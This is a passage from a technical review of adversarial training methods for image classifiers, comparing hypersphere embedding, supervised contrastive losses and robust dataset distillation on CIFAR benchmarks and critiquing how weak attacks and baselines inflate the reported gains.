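| TRADES | 82.95% | 56.17% | 52.19% |
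| TRADES with HE | 79.61% | 57.99% | 51.49% |
| TRADES with EMR | 83.03% | 56.89% | 52.73% |

EMR's gains under PGD are smaller than HE's, but they shrink less under AutoAttack. For PGD-AT, EMR's gain falls from 2.32 points to 1.89, while HE's falls from 7.50 to 1.57. EMR also added 0.76 to 1.32 points under AutoAttack to three other forms of adversarial training, which give difficult images more weight. An older penalty on the gradient of the loss, rather than of the scores, added 0.11 points to PGD-AT and 0.22 to TRADES.

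The baselines are the main reason for doubt. Pang and colleagues' ordinary PGD-AT network, trained with the highest of their three weight decays, did about as well as PGD-AT with EMR on clean images and under AutoAttack. Their result may be slightly optimistic, because they picked the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10, whereas Liu and Chan chose theirs on 2,000 images held out from training. For TRADES, increasing weight decay from $2\times10^{-4}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$ raised Pang and colleagues' AutoAttack accuracy from 51.85% to 54.64%, which is higher than any CIFAR-10 result for Angular-AT or EMR.

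### Hypersphere embedding on unbalanced data

HE should help most when some classes have far more images than others, because the larger classes then tend to have longer class vectors. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, using a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has fifty times as many images as its smallest and a version of CIFAR-100 with a ratio of ten. They found that rarer classes do have shorter class vectors in ordinary adversarially trained networks.

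HE, run from its official code, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 28.15% to 28.45% on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 and from 16.26% to 17.60% on CIFAR-100. Normalisation without a margin lowered AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.23%, which agrees with the Angular-AT ablation. It also reduced the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy from 34.18 points to 29.36, which Wu and colleagues see as a benefit. The gap shrank because clean accuracy fell by 5.74 points, while adversarial accuracy fell by 0.92.

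RoBal combines normalised vectors with a correction for class size, class-dependent margins and a TRADES penalty. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, added these parts one at a time to a ResNet-18. The correction for class size alone raised AutoAttack accuracy from 26.75% to 29.48%. Normalising the vectors then lowered it to 28.43%, although accuracy under PGD rose from 31.91% to 34.73%. The complete method reached 29.54% under AutoAttack, almost the same as with the correction alone. Yue and colleagues suggest that normalisation makes the gradients too small for a strong attack. However, PGD's steps don't depend on the size of the gradient, so a likelier explanation is that a flat softmax points the attack in a poor direction.

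The table collects the change in accuracy, in points, that each study measured when it added HE or, in the last row, normalisation alone.

| Study and training | Change under PGD | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | +3.40 | −0.15 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-10, TRADES | +4.86 | −0.95 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | +2.91 | −0.34 |
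| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-100, TRADES | +2.75 | −0.55 |
| Liu and Chan, CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | +6.81 | +1.57 |
| Liu and Chan, CIFAR-10, TRADES | +1.52 | −0.70 |
| Wu and colleagues, unbalanced CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | +2.43 | +0.30 |
| Wu and colleagues, unbalanced CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | +2.30 | +1.34 |
| Yue and colleagues, unbalanced CIFAR-10, PGD-AT with class-size correction | +2.82 | −1.05 |

Accuracy under PGD rises in all nine comparisons, but accuracy under AutoAttack rises in only three. HE makes TRADES worse each time, and Liu and Chan note that, according to HE's official code repository, the two also combine poorly. For PGD-AT with the full method, the five changes average about half a point. Pang and colleagues gained 0.81 points on a WRN-34-10 from label smoothing alone, a routine adjustment that trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class.

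## Supervised contrastive losses on attacked images

A supervised contrastive loss compares an image with other images, as the triplet loss does, whereas hypersphere embedding compares it with one vector per class. The contrastive loss differs from the triplet loss in using the whole batch at once and replacing the hinge with a softmax. In the best-controlled test of this loss with adversarial training, from 2021, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.5 points on two networks and lowered it by about as much on a third. Two newer methods have larger reported gains, but mostly against weaker attacks.

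### The loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, start from a label-free loss in which an image's only positive is another altered copy of itself, such as a different crop. They use the labels to add every other image of the same class. Let $c_{ia}=\hat z_i\cdot\hat z_a$ be the cosine between the unit-length embeddings of anchor $i$ and image $a$, and let $P(i)$ be the anchor's positives in the batch. The loss for one anchor is

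$$\ell_{\text{SupCon}}=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{c_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{c_{ia}/\tau}}$$

The sum in the denominator covers all other images in the batch, both positives and negatives. The temperature $\tau$ is the inverse of the scale $s$, so the $\tau=0.1$ that Khosla and colleagues chose corresponds to $s=10$.

Training has two stages. The first trains the network with the contrastive loss, applied to the output of a small extra network called a projection head. The second discards the head, freezes the rest and fits a linear layer with cross-entropy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for cross-entropy alone. With only one positive per anchor instead of many, accuracy fell to 69.3%.

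Khosla and colleagues tested robustness only on ordinary image corruptions, where the loss helped slightly. At the most severe level, accuracy was 26.9%, compared with 25.4% for cross-entropy.

### Temperature and the nearest negatives

The loss pushes the anchor away from every negative, but not equally. The share of the push that falls on negative $n$ is

$$w_n=\frac{e^{c_{in}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\notin P(i),\,k\neq i}e^{c_{ik}/\tau}}$$

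*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) shows that lowering the temperature concentrates the loss's penalty on the negatives closest to the anchor. The paper derives this for the label-free loss, but it also holds with labels. Suppose three negatives have cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 with the anchor. At a temperature of 1, their shares of the penalty are 42%, 35% and 23%. At 0.1, the nearest gets 88% and the farthest 0.2%. A low temperature therefore puts most of the weight on hard negatives without a separate search for them, provided the batch contains some.

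With a single positive $p$, the loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_n e^{(c_{in}-c_{ip})/\tau}\Big)$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the terms for negatives farther away than the positive vanish, and the nearest of the remaining negatives dominates the sum. Multiplied by $\tau$, the loss approaches

$$\big[\max_n c_{in}-c_{ip}\big]_+$$

In this limit, the contrastive loss is a triplet hinge on the nearest negative with a margin of zero. LMNN also ignores distant examples of other classes, but its margin penalises impostors slightly farther away than the target neighbour, which the contrastive loss ignores. When Wang and Liu trained a network directly on this limit without labels, it learned nothing useful.

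### What replaces the margin

At a workable temperature, the loss keeps falling noticeably as the gap widens, even after the positive is closer than the negatives, so it has a soft margin, but the user doesn't set that margin directly. With one positive and $N$ equally close negatives, the gradient with respect to the cosine gap falls to 1% of its maximum when the gap reaches $\tau\log(99N)$. At $\tau=0.1$, that gap is 0.46 for one negative and 0.99 for 200. The margin therefore changes with the batch size, and lowering the temperature to focus on near negatives shrinks it. With a hinge, the user sets the margin separately, and a loss of zero guarantees that the gap is at least that wide.

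Khosla and colleagues derive a triplet loss from the case of one positive and one negative. Its margin, $2\tau$, also shrinks with the temperature, but the derivation is loose. The first approximation requires the positive to be much closer than the negative, while the second requires the two to be about equally close. The resulting loss also has no hinge, so the $2\tau$ is a constant with no effect on training.

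Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, restore an explicit margin $\epsilon$. With the temperature absorbed into the cosines, their loss for each positive is

$$-\log\frac{e^{c_{ip}}}{e^{c_{ip}-\epsilon}+\sum_n e^{c_{in}}}$$

Apart from a constant, this loss is the CosFace loss with images in place of class vectors. It was designed for training sets with misleading correlations, such as a background colour that happens to go with one class, rather than for adversarial attacks.

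They also found that putting all the positives in the denominator makes them compete with one another. Suppose an anchor has two positives, at cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, and all its negatives are far away. At $\tau=0.1$, the closer positive has 98% of the softmax probability, but the loss is lowest when each has half. Training therefore pushes the anchor away from the closer positive and pulls it towards the other. If the loss makes all the images of a large class equally close to one another, they must collapse to a single point, because an embedding with a few hundred dimensions has room for only a few hundred distinct points that are all equally far apart.

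### Adversarial supervised contrastive learning

None of this limits how far a perturbation can move an embedding. In *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the original supervised contrastive loss and no attacked images. The model's accuracy was 93.80% on clean images and 0.0% under both PGD and AutoAttack.

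ASCL adds a supervised contrastive loss to adversarial training. Each image and its attacked copy serve as anchors, and each is always a positive for the other. The other positives are the clean and attacked images of the same class in the batch, and the negatives are those of all other classes. The loss acts on the last embedding with a temperature of 0.07. The full method also penalises differences between the network's predictions for an image and its attacked copy, much as TRADES does.

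An anchor in a batch of 128 images and their attacked copies has about 26 positives and 229 negatives. Bui and colleagues argue that many of these are uninformative. A shark is already far from a dog, and attacks can push two dogs towards different classes. They tried three ways of selecting fewer images, all based on the network's current predictions:

- Hard selection keeps only the negatives that the network assigns to the anchor's true class.
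- Soft selection keeps only the negatives that the network assigns to the same class as the anchor, whether or not that class is correct.
- Leaked selection uses the soft rule for negatives and also drops positives whose predicted class differs from the anchor's. It always keeps the anchor's own clean or attacked counterpart.

By the end of training, leaked selection kept 11.3 positives and 14.3 negatives per anchor. Its negatives resemble LMNN's impostors, but the selection uses no margin, so an image just on the correct side of the boundary is left out of the loss.

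On a small ResNet-20, AutoAttack accuracy was 40.9% with all images, 41.3% with hard selection, 40.4% with soft selection and 42.0% with leaked selection. Bui and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images for this network, so the best and worst selection rules differ by only 16 correctly classified images. Leaked selection needs fewer comparisons, but that difference is too small to show that it makes the network more robust.

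### The contrastive term on its own

Bui and colleagues isolated the contrastive loss and ran AutoAttack on the full test set for two larger networks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images, then under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.75% and 48.81% | 84.93% and 51.12% |
| With contrastive loss | 85.02% and 50.31% | 87.70% and 52.80% |
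| With prediction penalty | 83.73% and 49.39% | 85.96% and 51.87% |
| With both | 84.54% and 49.66% | 87.12% and 52.53% |

The contrastive loss alone adds 1.50 and 1.68 points under AutoAttack, and more than two points of clean accuracy. On the WRN-34-10, it lowers accuracy under 250 steps of PGD by 0.99 points, the reverse of the usual pattern for hypersphere embedding. The AutoAttack gain is therefore unlikely to come from making PGD miss adversarial examples. When training already includes the prediction penalty, the contrastive loss adds only 0.27 and 0.66 points under AutoAttack.

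On ResNet-20, by contrast, adding only the contrastive loss to adversarial training lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 36.1% to 34.7%, and larger weights on the loss did no better. The prediction penalty alone raised accuracy to 40.0%, so most of the full method's advantage on this network comes from the penalty. The larger networks were also trained with a different optimiser and without cross-entropy on clean images, so network size may not explain why the contrastive loss helped them but not ResNet-20.

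The measured gain also depends on the baseline here. Bui and colleagues report training the larger networks with settings from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, in which Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack with a plain WRN-34-10. The network trained with the contrastive loss scores 0.61 points higher than that one under attack and 1.63 points higher on clean images.

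Bui and colleagues attribute the gains to a lower ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between images of different classes. For clean images and their attacked copies on the ResNet-20, the ratio was 0.64 after adversarial training, 0.63 for ADR (an earlier method of theirs), 0.49 for ASCL and 0.48 for ASCL with leaked selection. Accuracy under PGD rose in the same order, from 48.1% to 51.5%, 52.7% and 53.7%. But the largest gain in accuracy, between adversarial training and ADR, came with a drop of only 0.01 in the ratio, so the ratio ranks these networks correctly but doesn't explain how robust they are.

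The choice of loss may matter less once training uses attacked images. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compared label-free contrastive, supervised contrastive and ordinary supervised learning, and found that adversarial training made the representations they learned more alike. Networks whose layers near the end represented clean and attacked images more similarly also tended to be more robust.

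A different method with the same abbreviation, from *Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, uses attacked images and labels to pre-train a network for later tasks.

### C-LEAD

Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025), in *C-LEAD*, also train on attacked images, but their contrastive loss uses no labels. For each image $x$ in a batch, they make one copy with PGD and another with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack. The loss averages two terms, one for each copy $x'$:

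$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(x,x')/\tau}}{e^{\cos(x,x')/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\cos(x,x_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $\cos(x,x')$ is the cosine between the two images' embeddings, and the $x_j$ are the other images, whatever their class. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, about 51 of an anchor's negatives belong to its own class, and the loss pushes them away, whereas a supervised contrastive loss would pull them closer. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2024) similarly argues that the lack of labels in an earlier method limits how well its features distinguish classes.

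Ghosh and colleagues train a ResNet in the same two stages as Khosla and colleagues, with the same temperature of 0.1. They do not specify which loss the training attacks increase in the first stage, when the network has no class scores to attack.

They tested only on CIFAR-10, with FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks. The table gives their comparison with other defences at 8/255. LAS-AT is a form of adversarial training that learns its attack settings, and ROC1 is another contrastive method.

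| Method and network | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 60.9% | 66.3% | – |
| PGD-AT, ResNet-34 | – | 56.02% | 53.91% |
| TRADES, ResNet-50 | 53.49% | 63.87% | – |
| LAS-AT, ResNet-18 | – | 61.09% | 58.22% |
| ROC1, ResNet-50 | 67.59% | 66.76% | – |
| C-LEAD, ResNet-50 | 55.28% | 68.67% | 59.85% |

C-LEAD has the highest accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy is 13 points lower under FGSM, which an attacker could choose instead. When the six methods are ranked by their lowest accuracy under any attack, C-LEAD comes fourth. The baseline results are no more reliable, since the 66.3% for plain adversarial training is 13 points above what Bui and colleagues measured on a ResNet-18 with 250 PGD steps.

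The PGD attack was evidently too weak, since it did less damage than single-step FGSM on all three C-LEAD networks. It also left undefended networks with 12.6% to 15.6% accuracy, whereas PGD normally reduces accuracy to almost zero. At a budget of 0.08, about two and a half times the usual, the ResNet-50 still had 57.56% accuracy under PGD, which is not credible.

Ghosh and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack or isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. They didn't train the same ResNet on the same attacked images with cross-entropy, so even a real gain over an undefended network could come entirely from training on attacked images.

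### Selecting low-margin cases in dataset distillation

Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class, chosen so that a network trained on them does nearly as well as one trained on all the data. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces C²R, a method meant to produce a synthetic set that also makes the network robust. It combines a rule for ordering the images with a contrastive robustness loss.

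The ordering uses the robust margin, the smallest lead of the true class over its closest rival that an attacker can produce within the budget:

$$m(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(g_y(x+\delta)-\max_{l\neq y}g_l(x+\delta)\Big)$$

where $g_l$ is the score of class $l$. C²R estimates $m$ with a short PGD attack, gives each image the score $[1-m(x)]_+$ and forms batches in order from the highest score to the lowest. The hardest images thus share a batch and serve as one another's positives and negatives.

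Li and colleagues justify this by arguing that the smallest margins dominate robust error. That isn't quite right, because robust error counts how many margins are zero or below. Raising the smallest margin from −5 to −4 leaves robust error unchanged, while raising one from −0.1 to 0.1 makes another image robust. Sorting also changes only the order and grouping of the images, not their weights in the loss.

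The contrastive robustness loss has the same form as the supervised contrastive loss. An anchor's positives are its attacked copy and the clean and attacked images of its class. C²R keeps a queue of recent embeddings for every class. Like TLA, it explicitly searches for negatives, using the embeddings in the other classes' queues that are most similar to the anchor. The total loss is a weighted average of the contrastive robustness loss and cross-entropy on the clean synthetic images.

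The ablation isolates the contrastive loss on CIFAR-10. It uses ten synthetic images per class and an attack budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Average accuracy under attack was 24.81% with neither component, 26.73% with the ordering alone, 26.04% with the contrastive loss alone and 28.41% with both. The contrastive loss adds 1.23 points by itself and 1.68 on top of the ordering. On three other datasets, it adds between 0.67 and 1.58 points by itself.

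The ablation's baseline of 24.81% equals the average accuracy of ROME under the five attacks other than AutoAttack, so the ablation appears to leave AutoAttack out. ROME is an earlier robust distillation method whose robustness term matches the average clean and attacked embeddings of each class. The ablation measures the effect of replacing that term rather than of adding a contrastive term to plain cross-entropy.

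Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the complete method, but the source they cite for it describes a variant called Adaptive Auto Attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ten images per class, averaged over five runs. D⁴M uses a diffusion model to generate typical images of each class and has no component aimed at robustness.

| Method | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
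|---|---|---|---|---|
| D⁴M | 20.14% | 32.19% | 18.51% | 5.07% |
| ROME | 24.01% | 28.89% | 16.10% | 2.03% |
| C²R | 29.12% | 30.56% | 18.95% | 2.31% |

At 2/255, C²R's lead over ROME falls from 5.11 points under PGD to 2.85 under AutoAttack, and its lead over D⁴M falls from 8.98 points to 0.44. D⁴M is ahead at 1/255 and 4/255. C²R does slightly better under PGD than under FGSM in this setting (29.12% against 28.24%), which also suggests that PGD missed adversarial examples. At the usual budget of 8/255, C²R's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 4.2% even under PGD, whatever the size of the synthetic set.
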